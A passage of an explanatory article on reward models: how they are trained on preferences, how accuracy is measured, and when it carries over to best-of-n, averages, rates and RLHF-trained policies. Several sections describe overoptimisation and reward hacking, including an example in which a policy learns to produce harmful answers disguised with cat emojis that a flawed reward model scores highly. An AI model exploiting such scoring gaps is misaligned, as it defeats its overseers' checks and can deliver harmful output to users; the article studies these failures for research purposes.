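# Whether reward models stay accurate on quantities computed from their scores

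## Reward models and what is computed from their scores

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to an output, most often a language model's answer to a prompt. Developers usually train it on records of which of two answers a person preferred, then use it to score far more answers than people could read. Reward models became a standard part of language-model development through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

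Developers also use the scores to pick the best of many answers, filter training data, compare two versions of a model, or estimate how often a model's answers are harmful. Most of these uses need something that the reward model was not trained to predict. A reward model's training target is the property whose labels it was trained to predict. A derived quantity is anything computed from the scores, such as a maximum, an average or a rate. The central question is when accuracy on the training target carries over to a derived quantity.

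### How a reward model learns

InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, set the pattern for much later work. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine answers give 36 comparisons. The dataset covered about 33,000 prompts. The reward model began as a 6-billion-parameter language model already trained to follow instructions. The team removed its last layer, which produces words, and trained the rest to produce a single number.

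The contractors' rankings say nothing about what that number should be. To get from comparisons to scores, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams. It gives each competitor a positive strength p, and the chance that i beats j is p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r turns this into

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

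where x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the training loss from this by maximum likelihood: the best scores are those that make the recorded preferences most probable. For one pair, the quantity to minimise is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

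If both answers have the same score, the predicted probability is one half and the loss is about 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by 2 points, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. Pairs that the model orders wrongly therefore contribute most to further training, while pairs it already orders correctly by a wide margin contribute almost nothing. The score difference is the predicted log odds that a labeller will prefer the higher-scoring answer, so a lead of 2 points means odds of about 7.4 to 1.

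The loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so adding a constant to all scores for one prompt (a prompt offset) leaves it unchanged. Before using the reward model's scores, Ouyang and colleagues shifted all of them by the same amount so that answers written by the contractors averaged zero.

Converting comparisons into probabilities requires assumptions about people. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) state these in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*: every answer has a fixed true utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between two such biases follows a standard logistic distribution. If the difference is Gaussian instead, the result is the older Thurstone model, which uses a slightly different curve in place of σ.

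They also note that a public arena that ranks chatbots by Bradley-Terry had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models, an average of more than 26,000 matches per model. In reward modelling, an answer is typically compared with only one other answer, once. The reward model therefore cannot score an answer from its own match record and has to infer the score from features that the answer shares with others in the data.

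### Scores from ratings, labels and instructions

Reward models are most often trained on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two other losses, for different kinds of data. When people rate answers on a numerical scale, the model can be trained to predict the rating s by minimising the squared error (r(x,y) − s)². When each answer has a yes-or-no label, such as whether the solution to a mathematics problem is correct, the usual choice is binary cross-entropy. The model outputs a probability p, and the loss is −log p if the label is yes and −log(1 − p) if it is no. A harm classifier can use the same loss with "harmful" and "harmless" as its labels. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, both of these losses penalise a score for being too high or too low even when the model ranks every pair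 of answers correctly.

A process reward model scores each step of an answer, not just the whole answer. Its training labels may record either whether a step is correct in itself or how likely the solution is to succeed from that step.

An LLM judge is a general language model used without special training. The developer gives it a question, two answers and written instructions on how to judge, and asks for a verdict of A, B or a tie. The developer can also ask for an absolute rating of a single answer. The instructions replace a training target, but checking the judge still requires labels from another source.

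### Pairwise accuracy

Developers mostly evaluate reward models by pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs that the reward model orders the same way as a reference score. The reference may be a human label or a stronger scorer used in place of one. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts a pair as correct when the reward model's score difference has the same sign as the reference difference, regardless of the size of either.

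A reward model's accuracy is always measured on a particular collection of answer pairs. The first widely used collection, RewardBench, has 2,985 prompts with two answers each. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), it includes chat answers with hand-checked preference labels, adversarial examples, correct and buggy versions of the same code, and requests that a model should or should not refuse. The same paper introduces a larger collection with 18,593 prompts and 113,836 answers, many of them labeled with preferences from a diverse group of people.

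*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) changed the format. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model must give its highest score to the one correct answer among four, so guessing yields 25% accuracy instead of 50%. The reference is mostly correctness, established by program checks, agreement between language models or manual verification. An accuracy of 75% therefore means different things on different benchmarks. Where the reference is human preference, 100% is not a realistic ceiling, because the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

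Developers train and benchmark reward models on picking the better of two answers, but often use the scores for something else. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) calls this an objective mismatch. In the standard case it gives, developers train the model as a classifier between a chosen and a rejected answer, then use its raw output in reinforcement learning as if it were a quantity of reward.

### The quantities people derive

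Several of the quantities computed from the scores involve the language model that produces the answers. Researchers call this model a policy, π, and write π(y | x) for the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x.

The quantity closest to the training target is the **difference between two answers' scores**, r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂). Pairwise accuracy depends only on its sign, but some uses also need its size. The Ties portion of RewardBench 2 contains questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Malik and colleagues use these questions to check whether the score gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored right answers. A reward model can score every right answer above every wrong one and still fail this test if it scores "red" far above "green".

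**Best-of-n** selection draws n answers from a policy and keeps the one with the highest score:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{i \le n} r(x, y_i), \qquad y_1, \dots, y_n \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x).$$

Picking the highest-scoring of n answers can serve a user directly, though it requires generating n answers for each one delivered. It can also supply training data. In rejection sampling, which Lambert traces through WebGPT, Llama 2 and other well-known systems, developers generate perhaps 10 to 30 answers per prompt, keep the top-scoring ones, and train the language model to imitate them. Some versions keep the best answer for each prompt, while others keep the highest-scoring answers across all prompts, which requires scores for different prompts to be comparable.

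The **average over a policy's answers** describes a whole model by one number:

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

Ouyang and colleagues used reward-model scores on held-out prompts to choose among versions of their instruction-tuned model. They used the same measure to choose a text to place in front of prompts to GPT-3. Two of them each spent an hour looking for the best text, and the text that gave GPT-3 the highest score won.

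A safety team more often wants the **share of answers that score above a threshold** t, P(r(x,y) > t). Ouyang and colleagues scored the toxicity of model outputs with Perspective API, a text-scoring service, alongside human ratings. To say that one model gives a quarter fewer toxic answers than another is to compare two such shares.

Here the level of the scores matters, and so does their calibration. Calibration is the agreement between a score, read as a probability or an expected label, and the actual labels. For example, about 80% of the answers that a calibrated harm classifier scores at 0.8 are harmful. A classifier can have perfect pairwise accuracy and still be poorly calibrated. If it gave every harmful answer 0.4 and every harmless one 0.3, it would order every pair of harmful and harmless answers correctly, but at a threshold of 0.5 it would classify every answer as harmless.

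In RLHF the derived quantity is itself a model, the **policy trained to maximise the score**. In the usual formulation it is the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The second term is a brake. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, in this case how far the trained policy has moved from its starting point π_ref:

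$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the new policy always gives an answer that the old one gave one time in a hundred, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The coefficient β sets how heavily a given divergence is penalised. InstructGPT's training included such a penalty to limit overoptimisation, in which raising the reward model's score no longer raises the reference score.

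The natural measure of success for a trained policy is regret, which is how much reference score developers lose by using the policy the reward model favours instead of the best available one. If J*(π) is the average reference score of policy π, the regret of the favoured policy π_r is max J*(π) − J*(π_r), where the maximum is over the available policies. A reward model can make many errors without causing regret if the policy it favours is as good as any other.

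Scores for unfinished answers bring in the future. The **prefix value** is the expected final score given the part written so far and the policy that will finish it:

$$V_\pi(x, y_{\le k}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y) \mid x, y_{\le k}\big].$$

If the final score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the prefix value is the probability of success from that point on. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a reasoning step as this probability. A search procedure can use prefix values to abandon unpromising beginnings early. Reinforcement-learning algorithms need them as a baseline for judging an answer, and Ouyang and colleagues started their estimate of this baseline from the reward model. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) cautions that a prefix value describes the expected outcome after continuation, not the intrinsic quality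 of the text so far. A clumsy opening has a high prefix value if the policy usually recovers from it.

Finally, a **composite** combines several scores into one, for example as a weighted sum:

$$r_{\text{comp}}(x,y) = \sum_j w_j\, r_j(x,y).$$

Liu and colleagues describe reward models trained on ratings of several attributes, whose predictions developers combine before use. When they use a weighted sum, the weights determine how much of one attribute can make up for a lack of another, and no single attribute's labels contain that information. The sum also depends on the scale of each score. A score that ranges over 10 points will dominate one that ranges over 1 unless the weights correct for it. Process reward models require a similar choice, because developers must combine the step scores into one score for the answer. Taking the mean lets good steps outweigh a bad one, while taking the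 minimum does not.

### Three ways for accuracy not to carry over

**The data may never have fixed the quantity.** Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give this possibility an exact form. Let f(R) be everything that a data source reveals about a reward function R, and let g(R) be what the user wants to compute. The data suffice if any two reward functions that agree on f also agree on g:

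$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

Where this condition fails, two reward models can fit unlimited data equally well and still give different answers to the user's question, so collecting more data of the same kind will not decide between them. Selection across prompts is a simple example. Lambert uses five prompts with four scored answers each, and none of the fifth prompt's answers is in the overall top five. Adding 1 to all four of that prompt's scores would put all four answers in the top five without changing the Bradley-Terry loss.

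**A quantity computed from a reward model's scores may depend heavily on errors that had little effect on the loss.** This can happen even if the data determine the quantity in principle. Suppose a reward model ranks 99 of 100 answers to a prompt perfectly but gives its top score to the worst answer. Only the 99 pairs that include the worst answer are misranked, out of 4,950, so pairwise accuracy is 98%. Best-of-100 still returns the worst answer, though the error might barely change an average over the same 100 answers.

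Some errors affect averages but not comparisons between answers from the same policy. Suppose that a reward model adds 0.3 points to any answer in a certain style, and that one policy always writes in that style while another never does. The bonus cancels when two answers from the same policy are compared, but the difference between the two policies' averages is off by 0.3. Razin and colleagues point out that accuracy also leaves out the variance of the scores across the answers that a policy is likely to give. Accuracy depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so it doesn't reflect how far apart the scores are.

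**Using the score may change which outputs get scored.** The two problems above can arise on a fixed set of answers, but optimisation replaces that set. Most of InstructGPT's comparison data came from policies not yet trained with reinforcement learning. During that training, however, the reward model scored answers from a policy that was changing in response to its scores. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy on an existing benchmark may be misleading because RLHF applies the reward model only to the current policy's answers to the RLHF training prompts.

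Best-of-n is a milder case because the policy stays the same, but the answers users see come from the top of its score range, where labelled examples may be scarce. Averaging scores over a fixed policy's answers does not affect which answers are included, although the policy may still write differently from the models that supplied the training pairs. Checking whether a reward model stays accurate under optimisation requires reference labels on the outputs that optimisation produces, which do not exist when the reward model is first trained.

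## The case that accuracy carries over

Every derived quantity is a function of the scores, so on the optimistic view, if the scores are nearly right, the derived quantities will be too, and a reward model that has passed one good test doesn't need a new test for each use. A few lines of algebra prove this for a reward model that is accurate on every possible output.

### Accuracy on every output

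Suppose the reward model's score r(x,y) is within ε of the reference score r\*(x,y) for every prompt x and answer y. This assumes the two scores share a zero point and a scale, so no prompt-dependent offset separates them. Let both scores run from 0 to 1, with ε = 0.05.

The difference between two answers' scores can then be off by at most 2ε, or 0.1, when one score is 0.05 too high and the other 0.05 too low. So the reward model orders a pair correctly whenever the reference scores are more than 0.1 apart. An average of scores can be off by at most ε, because an average of errors cannot exceed the largest of them. The same limit applies to a prefix value, since it is an average over possible completions. The gain from one model version to the next is a difference between two averages, so it can be off by at most 2ε.

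The highest score in a set of answers is also within ε of the highest reference score. However, the answer that the reward model picks can fall short of the best answer by 2ε, since the reward model may overrate the first and underrate the second. The argument for whole policies is the same. Let π\* be the policy with the best average reference score. The regret of π_r, the policy that the reward model favours, splits into three parts:

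$$J^*(\pi^*) - J^*(\pi_r) = \underbrace{J^*(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi^*)}_{\le\, \varepsilon} + \underbrace{J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi_r)}_{\le\, 0} + \underbrace{J_r(\pi_r) - J^*(\pi_r)}_{\le\, \varepsilon} \;\le\; 2\varepsilon.$$

The middle part cannot be positive, because π_r has the highest average reward-model score by definition. The limit of 2ε is the same however hard the developer optimises, whether by picking the best of 4 answers or the best of 4 million, or by using any amount of reinforcement learning.

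A rate, however, can be off by much more than ε. The reward model and the reference can disagree about whether an answer exceeds a threshold t only if both scores lie within ε of t, so the rate is off by at most the share of answers in that band. For example, if ε is 0.05 and 2% of answers score between 0.45 and 0.55, the rate at a threshold of 0.5 is off by at most 2 percentage points, but if 40% of answers score in that range, it could be off by as much as 40. A developer can compute this share from the reward model's scores, without labels.

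### Accuracy on average

No one can check a reward model on every possible answer. A test set estimates the average error over the distribution D that its answers came from. Suppose this average is ε. For a different policy π answering the same prompts, the error in the average score satisfies

$$\big|J_r(\pi) - J^*(\pi)\big| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}|r - r^*| \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\tfrac{\pi(y\mid x)}{D(y\mid x)}\,|r-r^*|\Big] \;\le\; C\,\varepsilon, \qquad C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{D(y\mid x)}.$$

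An answer's density ratio is its probability under π divided by its probability under D, and C is the largest such ratio. If π gives no answer more than twice as often as D does, the average score of π's answers is off by at most 2ε. If π gives answers that D never produces, C is infinite and the test error puts no limit on how far off that average could be.

For best-of-n, with D as the policy that supplies the draws, C is at most n. Best-of-n can return an answer only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times the chance of drawing it once. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives the exact ratio between the chance of returning an answer y and the chance of drawing it once. The ratio is n·F(y)ⁿ⁻¹, where F(y) is the share of answers that score no higher than y, and it reaches n only at the top of the score range.

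With ε = 0.05 and n = 16, the bound is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 20 draws it is 1, a bound that any reward model satisfies. The actual error may be far smaller, but the argument no longer guarantees a useful level of accuracy.

Two reward models can have the same average error of 0.05 but very different errors on their best-of-16 picks. A model that overrates every answer by 0.05 also overrates its best-of-16 pick by 0.05. Another model might score 95% of answers correctly but give the maximum score of 1 to the other 5%, which should get 0. Sixteen draws include at least one of these overrated answers with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 0.56. If no other answer scores 1, the second model picks a worthless answer 56% of the time.

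Root-mean-square error can separate these two models because it gives large errors more weight. It is 0.05 for the first model and 0.22 for the second. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure to bound the regret of best-of-n. The first part of the bound shrinks as n grows, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The second part grows as √n·ε, where ε is the root-mean-square error, because more draws are also more likely to include a badly overrated answer. At n = 16 and ε = 0.05, the second part is about 0.2, ignoring constants.

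That is much better than 0.8, but Huang and colleagues also prove that regret grows at about this rate in some cases. Even with the best choice of n, their general upper bound on regret shrinks only as ε to the power 2/3, so halving the error lowers the bound by a little over a third. A better selection rule can't remove the problem entirely, because for any method that works from samples and scores, they construct cases in which regret is at least ¼·√(C̄ε²), where C̄ is an average version of the comparison policy's density ratio.

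Similar factors appear in work on agents that act over many steps. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, define EPIC, a distance between reward functions, and prove that regret is at most a multiple of it. The multiple includes K, a ratio between how often the optimal policies make a transition and how often that transition is sampled to compute the distance. If developers sample transitions uniformly, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions, or 10 million for a small problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions. *STARC* (2023) adds that EPIC bounds the wrong kind of regret for most purposes, since a developer usually wants to know the loss relative to the total reward available.

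### Low test error with high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, ask which training distributions guarantee that low error leads to low regret. They measure error as an average over the training distribution D, divided by the true reward's range, and regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. They call D safe, for a given ε and a regret limit L, if every reward model with error of at most ε favours only policies with regret below L. A single counterexample makes D unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce it.

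Their first result supports the optimistic view. If D gives every possible output some positive probability, there is an ε small enough to make D safe. As the average error approaches zero, the error on each individual output must approach zero too, and eventually the learned and true rewards favour the same policies. Lukas Fluri, in a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, gives a sufficient condition:

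$$\varepsilon \;<\; \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{\text{range } J_R}{\text{range } R} \cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a) \cdot L.$$

Here R is the true reward, J_R is a policy's total reward, γ is the discount factor applied to later rewards, and D(s,a) is the probability of taking action a in situation s. For a chatbot, s is the prompt and a is the answer. The factors before the minimum multiply to at most 0.71, so the allowed error is at most 0.71 times the probability of the rarest output. If that probability is one in a billion and the developer accepts regret of 10%, the error must be below about 7 × 10⁻¹¹. The condition is tight to within a factor of √2, so a better proof could relax it only slightly.

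The second result shows that, for a fixed ε, a reward model with average error below ε under D can still lead optimisation to a bad policy. Suppose a bad policy's outputs have a combined probability of less than ε under D, and the reward model matches the true reward everywhere except on those outputs, where it gives the maximum. Its average error stays below ε, because it is wrong with probability less than ε and never by more than the full range. No policy can score higher than the bad one, so optimisation may well return it.

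Fluri gives the example of a chatbot whose reward model has learned to penalise harmful answers and reward refusals. Harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space will almost never appear in the training data. The reward model could give these answers the highest scores with hardly any effect on its test error, and a policy trained against it could learn to produce them.

Adding cat-emoji answers to the data would fix that one style, but there may be too many styles to cover. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies with no outputs in common, every possible training distribution is unsafe. For example, with ε = 0.01 and 100 such policies, the probabilities of their outputs add up to at most 1, so at least one policy's outputs have a combined probability of 1% or less. Fluri and colleagues also derive a set of linear inequalities that specify exactly which distributions are safe when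 training has no penalty. Computing these inequalities requires the true reward function, which the developer lacks.

### What a penalty changes

Fluri and colleagues also consider training with a penalty such as the one in RLHF. If the starting policy can be improved on under the true reward with the penalty included, a small enough ε guarantees that the trained policy has lower regret than the starting one. But for any fixed ε, there are still unsafe distributions. Bad outputs must be rarer in these than they would without a penalty, because the faulty reward model has to score them highly enough to outweigh the penalty while its average error stays low.

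Fluri et al. prove a version for standard RLHF, with Bradley-Terry training and a KL penalty. Training data drawn from the starting policy is unsafe if, for every prompt, that policy gives some bad answer a low enough probability. They expect real language models to meet this condition, because these models concentrate probability on a tiny fraction of possible answers.

The KL penalty can fail here even when the reward model's average error is tiny. With penalty coefficient β, the policy that RLHF aims for gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x)·exp(r(x,y)/β). Suppose β is 0.1, a bad answer has a starting probability of one in a billion, and all other answers score the same. Scoring the bad answer 2.1 points above the rest is enough to raise its probability to one half, but adds only about two billionths of a point to the average error. For rarer answers, the score needed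 grows only with the logarithm of the rarity, while the added error shrinks almost in proportion to the answer's starting probability.

The calculation holds only if the reward model can give such a high score. If scores must stay between 0 and 1, the same penalty prevents any answer from becoming more than e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as before. Huang and colleagues replace KL divergence with χ² divergence, which penalises the squared relative change in each answer's probability. This lowers the limit to roughly 1/β, or about 10, which makes the density-ratio bound useful again, but only if the developer is willing to keep the policy close to its starting point.

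### Errors in the model of the labeller

The bounds so far start from an error in the score. Preference training only measures the error in predicted choices, and the two errors can differ greatly because the logistic function flattens at both ends. Suppose labellers prefer one answer 99.9% of the time and the reward model predicts 99%. The prediction is off by less than one percentage point, but the score difference is 4.6 when it should be 6.9. This problem also affects regret bounds for RLHF. According to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), earlier bounds contained a factor that grows exponentially with the maximum reward.

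The Bradley-Terry model may also misdescribe how people choose. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study how far a small error in the assumed model of human behavior can move the reward parameters that a program infers from a person's actions instead of from comparisons. The program usually assumes that people choose better actions more often, and finds the parameters that make the observed actions most probable.

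In the worst case, a tiny error in the assumed model of human behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward parameters. For any problem with continuous actions and any dataset, Hong and colleagues construct a human whose behaviour is as close as desired to the assumed model in every situation, but for whom the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half the largest possible. They do this by changing the human's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset. In their illustration, the human is a billion times more likely than the model assumes to choose an action within a narrow window around the observed one, but only when the reward parameter is close to zero. If the window is narrow enough, this has almost no effect on the overall difference in behaviour, but it completely changes what the observed action implies about the reward.

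Their positive result rules out such spikes by assuming strong log-concavity: the log-probability of each action, as a function of the reward parameters θ, must curve downwards by at least a fixed amount c. Informally, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the parameters is bounded linearly:

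$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{human}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{assumed}})\big].$$

A linear bound can still have a large multiplier. If the program is wrong about how people expect the world to respond to their actions, the divergence on the right is at most 2|A|R_max/(1−γ)² times the size of that mistake, where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward and γ is the discount factor. With five actions, a maximum reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the multiplier is 100,000.

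In the experiments, errors grew much more gradually. Hong and colleagues simulated people who underestimated randomness or cared too little about the future in three small grid worlds, and people with other biases in the game Lunar Lander. They also recorded ten real players, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. As the assumed model came closer to the players' actual behaviour, the error in the inferred reward fell without sudden jumps. In each test, though, the only unknown to infer was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. A reward model has to learn a function over all possible answers, which leaves far more room for error.

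Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how Hong and colleagues measure error. Doubling a reward function changes its parameters but not the policy it favours. Two tiny reward functions with opposite signs are also close together, even though they favour opposite policies. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies the same way.

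By that measure, no model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward is robust to small errors in observed behaviour. A person who is almost indifferent between two options acts nearly the same whichever one they slightly prefer, so a small error can reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate also find that assuming even a slightly wrong discount factor can produce a reward function almost unrelated to the true one, whereas Hong and colleagues derive a linear bound for the same mistake. The results differ because Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one reward function from a well-behaved family, while Skalse and Abate consider all reward functions. Skalse and Abate accept that considering a smaller set might avoid some of their negative results, if that set still contained the true reward.

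Skalse and Abate show that if the program is wrong only about how consistently people choose the better option, the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly.

### Whether worst cases are typical

Defenders of the optimistic view can reply that these constructions need an adversary, which ordinary training doesn't supply. Hong and colleagues make this argument about their own negative result. Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than worst-case theory predicts, and leaves open how many real RLHF failures come from the mechanism in the paper.

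Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, provide a bound that shows how much depends on this reply. Let ρ be the correlation between the reward model's score and the reference score on outputs of the starting policy π₀, and let σ_r and σ\* be the standard deviations of the two scores. Then for any policy π that gives only outputs π₀ could give,

$$\frac{J^*(\pi) - J^*(\pi_0)}{\sigma^*} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_0)}{\sigma_r} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}\right).$$

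If the correlation between score and reference is 0.9 and scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 answers scores on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the bound guarantees a gain of 0.66 standard deviations in reference score. For the best of 64, it guarantees no gain. But if the score and the reference are jointly normal, the actual gain is 0.9 times the gain in score, or 1.59 standard deviations for 16 draws and 2.1 for 64, and drawing more answers always helps. The two calculations differ only in whether they assume that the relationship seen among ordinary answers continues among the highest-scoring ones.

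Laidlaw and colleagues tested five environments: simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin dosing, a small grid world, and RLHF with a larger reward model as the reference. In all five, the score used for training correlated with the true reward under the starting policy, but unrestricted optimisation left the agent with less true reward than it started with. Optimising for high scores was enough to find the errors, even though no one had built an adversarial reward model for these tests. However, the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks came from earlier research that had picked them as examples of this failure, so they show that it can happen without an adversary, but not how often it does. With a well-chosen penalty, training improved the true reward in all five environments.

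To support this reply, researchers therefore need reference labels on the answers that selection or training produces at the strength of optimisation developers intend to use. If the error among the top-scoring answers is close to the error overall, the factor of n in the best-of-n bound is too pessimistic for that reward model. Measured overoptimisation in language models is evidence against the reply, but reward models trained on easy problems have sometimes been used successfully to judge harder ones, which supports it. To say what is typical, researchers would also need to sample reward models and tasks without regard to whether they had already failed.

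Ruling out rare failures also requires a large sample. To conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 selected answers is badly overrated, a developer would have to label about 30,000 independently sampled selections and find none that are badly overrated.

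## Whether preference data determine the derived quantity

The bounds in the previous section assume that the scores have a small error. But some derived quantities can be wrong even if a developer has unlimited comparisons from labellers who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the reward model fits those comparisons perfectly. This is because two reward functions can predict exactly the same comparisons but give different values for these quantities.

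Skalse and colleagues give a condition for a data source to suffice, which depends on how the data will be used. They group reward functions that would produce identical data, so unlimited data reveal only which group contains the true reward function. The data suffice for a given use if all the functions in each group give the same result in that use. Later processing cannot restore lost information, so a developer who keeps only the ranks of the scores cannot recover their average.

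Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of how the intended use of an inferred reward function matters. A program that infers a person's reward function to imitate that person does not need to find the person's real intentions, as long as the imitation is good, but a program meant to find out what the person wants does need to find them. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) adds that an application may still nearly succeed if the reward functions the data leave open differ only slightly for its purposes.

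### Comparisons of whole trajectories

Skalse and colleagues study an agent that moves through a series of states. Each transition from state s to state s′ by action a earns a reward R(s,a,s′). A trajectory is a complete series of transitions, and its return is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted by γ. Labellers compare trajectories and prefer those with higher returns, subject to Bradley-Terry noise.

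Unlimited comparisons of this sort leave two things open. Transitions that the agent can never reach may have any reward at all. The rewards of reachable transitions are also free to change by potential shaping:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each state. Along a trajectory, each state's number enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the numbers cancel except at the start. The return changes by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state. Because labellers also compare trajectories with different starts, Φ must have the same value at all of them, and every return then shifts by one constant.

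Suppose a correct three-step solution to a mathematics problem receives rewards of 0, 0 and 1 for its steps, without discounting. Let Φ be 0 at the start, 0.5 after the first step, 0.7 after the second and 0 at the end. Adding the change in Φ at each step makes the rewards 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The total is still 1, so comparisons of whole solutions cannot distinguish the two reward functions. Even the exact return of every complete trajectory would not distinguish them, although they can score single steps and unfinished answers differently.

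Potential shaping is harmless if the developer only wants the best policy, since it preserves the optimal policies in every environment. To learn the step rewards themselves, the developer would need labellers to compare fragments of trajectories. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons among all possible fragments determine the reward of every possible transition. These include comparisons between a single transition and an empty fragment, which fix the zero point because the empty fragment's return is zero.

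### What noisy labels reveal

A labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry model provides more information about scores than one who never makes mistakes. Under this model, if 73% of labels favour the first of two answers, its score is 1 point higher, and if 88% do, it is 2 points higher. A labeller who never makes mistakes would choose the first answer every time in both cases, so their labels would show which answer scores higher but not by how much.

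The sizes of rewards matter, not just their order, when a derived quantity involves an average. Suppose three outcomes have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3. Rewards of 0, 1 and 1.5 would put them in the same order. But an action with an equal chance of the worst or best outcome has an expected reward of 1.5 under the true rewards, which is better than a certain reward of 1, and 0.75 under the others, which is worse. Skalse and colleagues find that, for this reason, noiseless comparisons are generally not enough to identify the optimal policy in an environment with randomness, although most of the other data sources they study are.

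Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to preserve the order of the true scores, because its purpose is to find good answers. They propose replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with an ordinary classifier that predicts, for each answer separately, whether it won its comparison. In tests that picked the best of 500 answers, these classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

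Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, but training with a KL penalty also depends on the gaps between them. Suppose that a prompt has two answers, 1 point apart, and that labellers only ever compare these two. The better one wins 73% of the time. Sun and colleagues score each answer by a classifier's log odds that it wins, which are +1 and −1 here, a gap of 2. With a penalty coefficient of 1 and equal starting probabilities, the optimal policy would give the better answer 88% of the time, rather than the 73% that the original 1-point gap would produce. A developer can compensate by adjusting the coefficient if the gaps are stretched by the same factor everywhere, but nothing ensures that they are.

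The information in the noise is only as good as the assumption about its shape. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result depends on the precise form of the noise, and on having enough labels to know the exact preference probability for every pair. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show what happens under a weaker assumption. Their reward model gives each answer a mean score r and a standard deviation s, so that it can represent disagreement among labellers. The probability of preferring the first of two answers is then

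$$\Phi_N\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right),$$

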